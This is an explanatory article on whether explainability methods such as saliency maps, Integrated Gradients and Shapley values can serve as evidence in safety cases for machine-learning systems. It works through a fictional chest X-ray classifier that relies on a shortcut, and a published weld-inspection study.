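# Explainability Methods as Evidence in Safety Arguments for Machine Learning

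## What is a safety argument, and why add explanations to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In many safety-critical industries, engineers write one before a system enters service, and an assessor or regulator checks it for gaps. Writing one for a machine-learning model is harder than for ordinary software because a training algorithm, not a programmer, determines the model's behaviour by fitting it to examples. Tests show how often the model gives the right answer but not what the answer depends on, and a model can be right for a reason that will not hold in a different hospital or on a different road. Explainability methods produce human-readable accounts of what a model's outputs depend on. Some safety engineers propose using these accounts as evidence in the safety case, but critics doubt that they can support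 the argument.

### Hazards, claims and evidence

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian ahead. A safety requirement is a condition that the system must meet to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. For a learned component, engineers have to restate the requirement several times before they can test it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building safety cases for such components, and uses a pedestrian crossing as an example. At the level of the car, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. The requirement on the model defines "correct position" geometrically, so that no box the model draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10%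 larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. For a model that screens X-rays for cancer, engineers would instead set required rates of true and false positives, based on how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the output.

The following example and its figures are fictional. A company trains a neural network to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays so that radiologists can read the flagged scans first. The training images come from two hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre where most patients have pneumonia, and its radiographers place a small metal marker on the plate, which appears as a bright letter in the corner of every image. Hospital B uses no marker and sees little pneumonia. The company wants to install the classifier at hospital C. The hazard is that a patient with pneumonia goes untreated for hours because the classifier did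 not flag the scan and it stayed at the bottom of the queue. The company sets a safety requirement that the classifier flag at least 90% of pneumonia cases.

In a safety case, that requirement turns into a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence: test reports, analyses, records of review. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a diagram language for this hierarchy. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) fixes its shapes. A rectangle, or "goal", holds a claim; a circle, or "solution", holds a reference to an item of evidence. A minimal tree for the X-ray classifier has four boxes:

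- **G1** (rectangle, at the top): The classifier is acceptably safe for ordering the X-ray queue at hospital C.
- **G2** (rectangle, under G1): The classifier flags at least 90% of pneumonias.
- **G3** (rectangle, under G1): The classifier's output depends on the lungs and not on incidental features of the image.
- **Sn1** (circle, under G2): Report of a test on 2,000 X-rays that the company kept out of training.

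Arrows run from G1 to G2 and G3, and from G2 to Sn1. The tree's author asserts that G2 and G3 together suffice for G1, and that the test report suffices for G2. According to the standard, using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument", but it lets a sceptical reader see which step to challenge. A full tree would also state the reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals (a "strategy"), the context in which a claim holds, such as the types of X-ray machine in use, and any assumptions the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

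In this notation, the text in a solution must be a noun phrase, because evidence is not itself a claim. An engineer who wants to file a heat map under G3 must therefore state, in the rectangle above it, exactly what the heat map is supposed to show.

Nothing in the argument supports G3 yet. GSN marks an undeveloped goal like this with a hollow diamond below its box. Hawkins and colleagues also use a diamond in their template for arguments about learned models. They develop the branches for performance and for robustness (how well the model copes with inputs somewhat different from its training data), but leave a diamond where other requirements, including interpretability, might go. They call interpretability a "soft constraint" and accept it as a safety requirement only where the engineer can link it to a safety outcome. In the X-ray example, the engineer can make that link directly, because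 patients at hospital C will wait if the output does not depend on the lungs.

### Why software assurance does not transfer

With conventional software, an engineer could support a claim like G3 by reading the program. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual life cycle, in which developers define requirements, refine them into a design, write code from the design, and verify at each stage that the key safety requirements are preserved. Developers of learned models instead train on data, measure performance, then adjust and retrain until they are satisfied with the results.

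*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how DO-178C, the foundational standard for aviation software, applies to a trained network. Under DO-178C, developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and back. They must also measure structural coverage, meaning which statements and branches their tests executed. Code that no requirement-based test reaches may contain a function that nobody asked for.

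Neither traceability nor coverage works as a check on a neural network. The network's code is a short series of multiplications and additions that would look the same whether the network detected pneumonia or debris on a runway. Its behaviour depends on the weights, the many numbers that training sets. Nobody can identify which weights implement "look at the lungs", so a developer cannot trace that requirement to them. Full coverage, meanwhile, is too easy to achieve. Every input passes through the same arithmetic, so a single random test input can execute 100% of the code, a result that Dmitriev and colleagues take from earlier work. The developer therefore learns nothing about unintended behaviour from full coverage.

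They did find a way to certify networks for minor functions. DO-178C grades software from A to E by how bad a failure would be, and at level D, the second lowest, the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply. This does not help at levels A to C, where failures are more serious. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, starts from the same observation that a network's parameters matter at least as much as its code. It proposes tracking the data, the training process and the test results instead. These records document how the weights were produced but do not explain what they compute.

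The problem of tracing stems from a missing specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) points out that many learned systems have no clear, pre-defined specification to check the model against. If someone could write down which pixel patterns amount to pneumonia, the company could program the rule and skip the training. Hawkins and colleagues observe that developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data, which leaves them with little to rely on when the events that matter are rare. In the fictional case, the data encode something like "separate the pneumonias at A and B from the other scans". Both a rule about lungs and an unwanted rule about markers satisfy that requirement.

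### Shortcuts, and why good test scores permit them

Suppose the network has learned to flag every image with the marker and no others. The 2,000 test images come at random from the same pool as the training images: 1,000 from hospital A, of which 800 show pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, of which 50 do. The network flags all 1,000 images from A. It catches 800 of the 850 pneumonia cases, or 94%, so G2 appears to hold by a clear margin. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%. Hospital C doesn't use markers, so the network flags no images there. If 50 in every 1,000 patients at C have pneumonia, the network misses all of them, but its accuracy is 95%, higher than in the test.

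The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape.

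At least three rules fit their training pictures: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Rules that agree on every picture in a test set get the same score on it, even if they would differ on other pictures. Such agreement is likely because developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so any accidental regularity in the pool ends up in both. Collecting more data does not reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large datasets keep their systematic biases, and that some shortcuts are patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Real radiology models have taken shortcuts too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reviews a case in which models recognised a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it.

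The company should also test on different data, and a few hundred labelled scans from hospital C would expose the marker rule. But such a test only catches shortcuts that fail on the test data. Randomising the size of the stars and moons, for example, would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule. Results from hospital C are also weak evidence about hospital D, or about C after it replaces its X-ray machines. A well-supported G3 would cover images that nobody has tested, because it is a claim about what the output depends on. That makes it a stronger claim than any test score, and harder to support. McDermid and colleagues think that assurance for machine learning is unlikely ever to match the rigour of conventional software assurance, and they expect explanations to take on a larger role partly for that reason.

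### Families of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, while a global explanation concerns the whole model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which an inherently interpretable model does not need. The term "explainability" has no settled meaning. Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, part of the York guidance for safety engineers, uses "explainable" for accounts of both single decisions and whole models, whereas *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses "explainability" only for individual predictions and "interpretability" for the model's overall logic.

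An attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Others mask parts of the image and record how the output changes. On the fictional X-rays, the map would ideally show a hot spot over the marker.

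Concept analysis examines a network's internal activations, the numbers that its middle layers compute. The analyst looks for a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that is associated with a human idea such as "leg", "wheel" or "cloudy lung tissue". The analyst then measures how much the output changes as the activations move in that direction. The results can cover a whole class of images, so they are closer to a global explanation than a single heat map is.

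A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the outputs of the complex one. A surrogate fitted over the whole dataset serves as a global explanation. The popular method LIME fits a local surrogate. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as attributions, so LIME is both a surrogate method and an attribution method.

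A counterfactual explanation is a local, post-hoc explanation that changes an input as little as possible to get a different output from the model. For example, if erasing a bright letter in the corner of a scan changes the output from "pneumonia" to "clear", the engineer learns that the model's output for that scan depended on the letter.

Inherently interpretable models, such as short decision trees and linear regressions, perform computations that a person can follow. The model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check that the two match. McDermid and colleagues caution that these models are less powerful than many alternatives and may not perform well enough. Others hold that critical decisions should rely only on inherently interpretable models.

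### Three uses of the same heat map

During development, explanations help with debugging. An engineer at the fictional company sees hot spots in the corners of the scans, crops the corners and retrains. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, lists similar purposes, such as finding gaps in the data and tracing the cause of a known flaw. The explanation only has to provide a hint, because the engineer can check it by covering the marker and running the network again, and loses only an afternoon if it was wrong.

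In operation, explanations help the people who work with the system. A radiologist might use the heat map next to the scan to decide whether to believe a flag, and an investigator might want to know what drove the output after an accident. These users mostly need local explanations, which concern a single output, and they can compare each explanation with the case in front of them.

Explanations can also serve as evidence before deployment, which is the subject here. Such an explanation goes under G3, as one of the reasons for putting the classifier into service. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations could form a key part of a safety case. Their example is two networks that predict when a patient can come off a ventilator, which are nearly equal in accuracy but differ in the features they weigh. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes including explanations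 in the hazard logs and clinical safety cases of England's health service. In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues object that the popular methods produce the wrong kind of output at some stages of a driving system's life, because the safety analysis needs a chain from cause to effect and SHAP, a widely used attribution method, returns a ranked list of features.

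Evidence should also be kept apart from debugging because the two use heat maps differently. A heat map that highlights the marker helps an engineer debug the network. Someone writing a safety case wants to show a regulator heat maps that don't highlight the marker, and conclude that the network ignores it. That conclusion follows only if the method would have highlighted the marker if the network had been using it.

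## What must hold for an explanation to support a safety claim?

Suppose the fictional X-ray company crops the corners off its images, retrains the network and draws new heat maps, in which the hot spots lie over the lungs. The company files the maps under G3, the claim that the output depends on the lungs and not on incidental features of the image. It wants the assessor to conclude that the classifier is now safer for patients at hospital C. Getting from the maps to that conclusion takes four premises:

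1. Faithfulness: the maps report what the network's outputs in fact depend on.
2. Representative inputs: the scans behind the maps resemble the scans that the network will process at hospital C.
3. Sound review: the person who reads the maps can tell appropriate features from inappropriate ones.
4. Safety relevance: a network that relies on appropriate features is less likely to miss a pneumonia.

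Faithfulness, representative inputs and sound review together support G3. Safety relevance connects G3 to G1, the claim that the classifier is acceptably safe. The conclusion needs all four premises, so doubts about them accumulate. An assessor who was 90% sure of each premise, with independent doubts, would be only about 66% sure of all four.

### Faithful or merely plausible?

A heat map over the lungs is plausible because it looks right to a radiologist, but it is faithful only if the network's output depends on the lungs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for keeping these two properties separate. One of their examples is a language system with an extra component that writes a justification for each output. Developers train that component on justifications that people wrote, so it learns to produce convincing text whether or not the text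 matches the model's computation. Similarly, a program could colour in the lungs on every scan without running the network, and radiologists would still find its maps plausible.

Real methods do run the network, but they can still miss what its output depends on. The company's original network relied on the metal marker, for example, but a gradient-based map could miss this because gradients measure only the effect of very small changes. If the marker is bright enough to push the output close to its maximum, dimming it slightly changes almost nothing. The marker then gets a score near zero, even though erasing it would flip the output, and the hot spots appear elsewhere, quite possibly on the lungs.

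A radiologist can't detect this failure by studying the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against correct answers provided by people, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. By that standard, a company that compares its heat maps with radiologists' outlines of the diseased tissue has measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

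An explanation can help users even if it isn't faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these maps because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the maps would contain no information about how the classifier reached its output. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests on the network itself, such as erasing the pixels that a heat map highlights in an image and running the network again.

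Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to inherently interpretable models, whose interpretability they treat as a claim that still needs verifying. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words. Some researchers took these weights as a ready-made explanation until others found reasons to doubt their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would prefer to grade faithfulness, either by model and task or by region of the input space. The company would then state which network and kinds of scan it had checked the maps for, and how faithful they were.

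### Which scans, and whose judgement?

Suppose many patients at hospital C are X-rayed with monitoring leads on their chests, but no patients at hospitals A and B are. If the company uses scans from A and B, its maps will show nothing about leads, even if they are perfectly faithful, because none of the scans contains one. If the network treats a lead as a sign of healthy lungs, the company will find out only after installation.

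Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the general problem as one of sampling. Engineers can examine only a sample of all possible inputs, and that sample must both represent the conditions of use and reveal failures. These aims can conflict because failures are not spread evenly over the inputs. A sample representative of an ordinary week at hospital C may contain very few of the unusual scans on which the network fails. Burton adds that for a setting as complex as driving, nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

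A reviewer then has to interpret the heat maps, which show where the image affected the output but not which property of the image at that location affected it. Suppose hospital A's scanner leaves a fine grain on its images that is clearest against the dark of the lungs. A network that had learned to detect the grain would produce maps with hot spots over the lungs. The maps would be faithful, and a radiologist would probably approve them. Researchers have tested how well reviewers avoid such mistakes.

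A reviewer who knows exactly which property mattered to the network still needs a standard for judging whether it is appropriate, and McDermid and colleagues point out that explanations do not supply one. An explanation describes the model. It may show that a feature carries a large weight, but it does not justify that weight the way a doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis. Both the marker and the cloudy lung tissue got their weights because they helped the model produce accurate results in training. To learn why the tissue should count and the marker should not, an assessor has to ask the people who chose the data and trained the model, whom McDermid and colleagues hold answerable for the choice.

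The judgement can be hard even when the explanation is a short list of named features. In the ventilator example from the same paper, one network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender and age, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues consider it over-simplistic to infer that the first network is less biased, because making a model blind to such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. They see the list as a way to help a regulator ask the right questions.

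### The right place and the wrong answer

A patient at hospital C has early pneumonia, visible as a faint patch behind the heart. The heat map for the scan is hottest on that patch, the map is faithful, and the radiologist who reviews the map agrees that the patch is what matters. But the network gives the scan a score of 0.4, below the company's threshold of 0.5 for flagging it, so the scan stays at the bottom of the queue and the patient waits for hours. The opposite error can also occur, because fluid from heart failure clouds the lungs too. A network may flag it as pneumonia while relying on exactly the tissue that a radiologist would examine.

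So in the safety case, G3 can be true while G2, the claim that the classifier flags at least 90% of pneumonias, is false. Removing a shortcut may make the test results worse, because the marker did predict pneumonia at hospitals A and B.

The ventilator networks show that using more clinically sensible features can make practically no difference to performance. One network gave almost no weight to age and gender, and gave more weight than the other to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation. On the test patients, its accuracy was 86.5%, against 87.1% for the other network. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model, was 0.94, against 0.93.

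Hot spots over the lungs might make a difference for patients unlike those in the test data, which is the usual reason for caring about features. But the company would need evidence for that too. It could train several networks, some with hot spots over the lungs and some without, and compare how many pneumonias each group misses at a hospital that supplied no training data.

### A specimen from weld inspection

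In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) infer that a model is sound from its use of sensible features. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British regulatory principle that requires operators to reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefits. Three of the five researchers work at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The team trained a network to classify radiographs of steel welds as sound or as showing one of three defects: cracking, porosity (small cavities in the metal) or lack of penetration (which leaves weld metal missing).

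The researchers then drew two saliency maps for one radiograph that the network had correctly classified as lack of penetration. One map scored each pixel by the size of the gradient of the class probability. The other used Grad-CAM, which takes gradients from a late layer of the network to reduce noise. Both highlighted the dark horizontal line where metal was missing. The researchers describe this match with the visible defect as "evidence towards the model's valid decision process".

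Their results on 246 test radiographs help to show how far that evidence reaches:

| True state of the weld | Radiographs | Correctly classified | Defects classified as "no anomaly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | – |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Faithfulness has some independent support here. Di Francesco and colleagues also made a counterfactual by adjusting the pixels step by step until the network's output changed to "no anomaly". The adjustments they point out lie along the same dark line. This tests the network itself, but only for one image. The review was easy because an engineer can see the missing metal on the radiograph without help.

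A bigger problem is that the input is not representative. The radiograph comes from the only class in which the network made no errors. The paper includes no map for any of the nine defective welds that the network passed as sound, which are the dangerous errors. This also weakens safety relevance, because a valid decision process for missing metal does not help detect porosity. The network passed 7 of the 45 porous welds, or about 16%. The paper's cost model puts full automation at about £2,424 per porous weld, against £850 for a human inspector, who is assumed to be perfect.

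They compare inspection strategies using the test errors and the costs of repair and failure, so neither the comparison nor their recommendations depend on the saliency map. They also warn safety auditors against relying on "cherry picked" instances.

### The place of explanations in published schemes

Safety researchers have developed argument patterns, which are reusable templates for safety arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer one for the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its safety-critical setting. To support this claim, engineers have to show that they use the right explanation method, in the right format, at the right time, in the right setting and for the right audience.

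Ward's York guidance lists what an engineer may have to explain: the learning algorithm, the overall logic of the model, a single decision, or how the model's parameters relate to human concepts. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* adds that engineers must evaluate explanations separately for user satisfaction and for faithfulness to the model. Tests of user satisfaction do not measure faithfulness.

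An interpretable model can still rely on the wrong features. The rule "flag the scan if the marker is present" would meet any standard of interpretability, but it would miss every case of pneumonia at hospital C. An argument based only on interpretability can therefore show that an explanation is faithful and readable to the reviewer, but other parts of the safety case have to show that the inputs are representative and that the explanation is relevant to safety.

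Burton starts from the failure rate and asks what each kind of evidence contributes to an estimate of it. He defines four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate, for example by testing on representative inputs;
- evaluation of the model's weaknesses, including how its errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them and how robust it is to small changes in the input;
- measures during operation that catch errors before they cause harm, such as plausibility checks or a second sensor;
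- measures during design that make errors less likely, such as better criteria for choosing training data.

Heat maps belong to the second category, under "introspective measures". Burton notes that these may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, and he uses them to complement other analyses or increase confidence in their results. In his example, an engineer starts from a model's known failures on particular inputs and uses heat maps to look for the cause, which is the reverse of what the X-ray company is doing.

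Burton also requires engineers to argue, for all evidence in this category, that the method measures the property accurately and that the property correlates with the remaining safety-relevant failures. For heat maps, these are the premises of faithfulness and safety relevance. The final step from the evidence to the real failure rate is always inductive. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" and says that the aim is to make it as small as possible. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role in healthcare safety assurance but are not sufficient in themselves.

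A more recent scheme gives explanations their own category. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in them into seven families, including testing, expert judgement, data from operation, and "mechanistic or interpretability evidence". This last family includes attribution maps and the tracing of internal features, as well as formal proofs about parts of a system. It is used mainly in causal arguments, which justify safety by identifying why failures happen and showing that a mitigation removes the cause.

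Lee and colleagues list only six studies that explicitly use explainability evidence, including the one by Ward and Habli, and infer that four more do. By comparison, they list around forty that explicitly use testing and other empirical evidence. They also found that many safety cases do not state quality criteria for their evidence, such as independence, coverage and reproducibility. A set of heat maps would have the same defect if the company kept no record of how it chose the scans.

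### How much is a clean map worth?

The figures in this example are invented. An assessor believes there is a 20% chance that the company's network relies on a shortcut. The company then produces a clean map, meaning one with no hot spot on anything inappropriate. The company's method gives a clean map for 95% of sound networks and 70% of networks that rely on a shortcut.

Among 1,000 networks about which the assessor had the same 20% doubt, 800 would be sound and 200 would use a shortcut. Of the sound networks, 760 would give a clean map, and so would 140 of those with a shortcut. Networks with a shortcut would then produce 140 of the 900 clean maps, so seeing a clean map lowers the assessor's doubt from 20% to about 16%.

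Now suppose the company has a better method, which gives clean maps for only 10% of shortcut networks. The sound networks still produce 760 clean maps, but the shortcut networks produce only 20. The probability that a network with a clean map relies on a shortcut falls to 20 in 780, or about 3%.

Both maps could look identical to the assessor. Their value as evidence depends on how often a shortcut network would have produced the same clean map. The company would have to measure this, for instance by training networks on data with planted shortcuts and counting how many of those shortcuts the method exposes.

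Concluding from a clean map that the network is sound is abductive reasoning, an inference from an observation to its likely cause. Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning is prone to confirmation bias unless someone cross-checks it. In their template for root-cause arguments, the engineer names competing hypotheses and runs tests to distinguish them, for example by removing parts of the system or using counterfactuals. For a clean map, the competing hypotheses are that the network relies on the lungs and that the method fails to detect the shortcut.

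More maps do not necessarily strengthen the evidence, because they come from the same method and the same network. If the method gives the marker a low score on one scan because the output is already near its maximum, it will probably do so on the next scan as well. If each map were an independent piece of evidence, ten clean maps from the weaker method would lower the probability of a shortcut to about 1%. In the extreme case, in which a network's maps are either all clean or all suspicious, the probability after ten clean maps is 16%, the same as after one map.

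### Finding a fault and showing that none exists

The network has a fault on a scan if its output for that scan depends on something inappropriate. An engineer can prove that the network has faults with one confirmed example, but proving that it has none would require covering every scan that hospital C will ever take. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same imbalance in research on explanation methods. A single counterexample can show that a method is not faithful, while proving that it is faithful would require a very large number of examples, or even the entire input space.

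Even without proof, the company can put an upper limit on how common faults are. In a second hypothetical example, reviewers examine heat maps for 300 scans and find no fault. If a proportion *p* of all scans had a fault, the chance of drawing 300 scans without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%.

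The statement holds only if the 300 scans are a random sample from the conditions of use and the review catches every fault. If the scans come from hospitals A and B, the limit applies only to those hospitals. If the review catches only half of the faults, the limit doubles to about 2%. If the explanation method cannot reveal a particular shortcut, the review catches none of the faults that shortcut causes, and the 300 clean maps set no limit on how often those faults occur.

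Even under ideal conditions, establishing a tighter limit takes a lot of reviewing time. At a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, a fault rate of 1% would affect two scans a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 maps and find no faults, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per map.

Reviewing the same 300 maps is much more likely to expose a common fault than a rare one. If the reviewers spot the fault in every affected scan they review, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one case when the fault affects 1 scan in 100, but only about a 26% chance when it affects 1 in 1,000.

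An imperfect method also gives stronger evidence when it finds something. In the example of the 1,000 networks, the weaker method gives a suspicious map for 60 of the 200 shortcut networks and for 40 of the 800 sound ones. This table gives the probability of a shortcut after each result, starting from 20%:

| | After a clean map | After a suspicious map |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker method (exposes 30% of shortcuts) | 16% | 60% |
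| Better method (exposes 90% of shortcuts) | 3% | 82% |

The weaker method misses most shortcuts, but a suspicious map from it still triples the assessor's doubt because false alarms are rare. The method produces suspicious maps for 30% of shortcut networks and 5% of sound ones. Clean maps are common for both kinds of network, so a clean map does little to tell them apart. A method therefore needs a low rate of false alarms to be good at finding faults, but a low rate of misses to support the claim that there are none.

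A suspicious map also gives the engineer something specific to check, such as a marker to cover, which a clean map does not. If the engineer confirms a fault and retrains the network to remove it, the weights change, so the company cannot use the old network's clean maps as evidence about the new one.

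## Do saliency maps show what a model relies on?

Whether a method would expose a shortcut depends on how it calculates its maps, and very different calculations can produce maps that look alike. In the formulas here, f(x) is the network's score for "pneumonia" on the scan x, and xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j.

### Four ways to score a pixel

The simplest method scores pixel j by the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. The gradient can be near zero even for a decisive pixel if the output is already close to its maximum, as with the metal marker earlier.

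Integrated Gradients gets around this by taking gradients at many points. The engineer picks a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of every feature and is often a black image. The method blends the baseline gradually into the scan and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at the point b + t(x − b)] dt

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the scan and for the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

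Grad-CAM gives up fine detail. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over each grid to get a weight, αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

In many networks the grids have 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a small marker falls in the same cell as whatever surrounds it.

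Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest have their baseline values. A feature's score is its average contribution over every order in which one could add the n features:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature j. An image has far too many such sets of pixels to evaluate them all, so SHAP estimates the sum from a sample of sets and masks pixels in groups.

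Saliency methods can give different results even for a toy classifier with two inputs. Let m be the brightness of the marker and c the cloudiness of the lungs, both between 0 and 1, and let the output be 2m + c, capped at 1. One scan has m = 1 and c = 0.5, so the sum is 2.5 and the output is 1.

The gradient is zero for both inputs because a slight change to either leaves the output at the cap. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of m = c = 0, the sum reaches the cap 40% of the way from the baseline to the scan. The gradients are 2 for the marker and 1 for cloudiness until that point, and zero afterwards. The marker therefore scores 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and cloudiness scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. The Shapley values average over two orders. If the marker comes first, it contributes 1 and cloudiness contributes nothing. If cloudiness comes first, each contributes 0.5.

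| | Marker | Cloudiness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fall in output if erased | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row of this table correctly answers a different question about the same model. A sceptical assessor would probably ask the one answered in the last row.

The baseline matters as much as the method. If the engineer uses a white baseline, the marker's pixels have the same value there as in the scan, so xⱼ − bⱼ is zero and so is the marker's score. The map doesn't highlight the marker, even though the model would flag any scan that has one.

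### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

A faithful attribution can still mislead the reviewer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues. A model has to recover a signal z, which is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, from two measurements:

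x₁ = z + noise
x₂ = noise

Both measurements contain the same noise. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting the disease, because the noise is unrelated to it. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, which makes them equally important as measured by the size of the gradient.

The attributions look even stranger for some patients, such as a sick patient (z = 1) whose noise is −1. For this patient, x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1, and the model correctly outputs 1. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both equal weight times value, so they attribute 0 to x₁ and the full 1 to x₂, the measurement unrelated to the disease.

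Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise. Wilming and colleagues show that the best model puts some weight on such a feature whenever the noise in the two measurements is correlated, however weakly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports an earlier simulation in which many methods, including SHAP and LIME, assigned importance to suppressors. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice.

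Whether this counts as an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target, and x₂ has none. The attribution is correct under the definition of faithfulness used here, because the output depends on x₂. A reviewer would be mistaken, however, to read the map as a list of signs of disease.

Suppose a network measures the brightness of an empty corner of the X-ray to correct for overexposure in the lungs. The heat map lights up the corner, exactly as it would for the marker, so a reviewer may reject a sound network. Haufe's group proposes computing how each feature covaries with the output, which gives x₂ a score of zero in this example. But that score hides the network's dependence on the corner, which would also be risky in a safety case. If the corner and the lungs at hospital C have separate noise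 of the same size, the output x₁ − x₂ has twice the noise variance of x₁ alone, and the network would do better to ignore the corner. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the problem causally: z and the noise both influence x₁, so x₂ becomes informative about z only once x₁ is known. The score does not include this causal background, which an engineer needs to interpret it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

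*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) examines whether a user can tell from an attribution how changing one feature would affect the output. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the sense above, and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method must give every feature the score it would have got on its own.

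The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any way the user specifies inside the interval and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

One could use a rule to choose between any two behaviours inside the interval, such as "the output ignores the marker" and "the output rises with the marker". Here, the rule's sensitivity and specificity are its success rates on the least favourable model of each kind. Under the two conditions, these rates cannot add up to more than 1 if the rule uses only the attribution, so by this measure it is no better than a coin toss.

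The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b). Let the baseline be a scan with no marker. Model A outputs 0.5 whatever the marker's brightness. Model B's output is 0.5 with no marker, falls steadily to 0.1 at half brightness, and rises steadily back to 0.5 at full brightness. On a scan with a full-strength marker, both models give the marker an attribution of zero, yet dimming it by a tenth changes B's output by 0.08 and leaves A's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for every possible value of the attribution.

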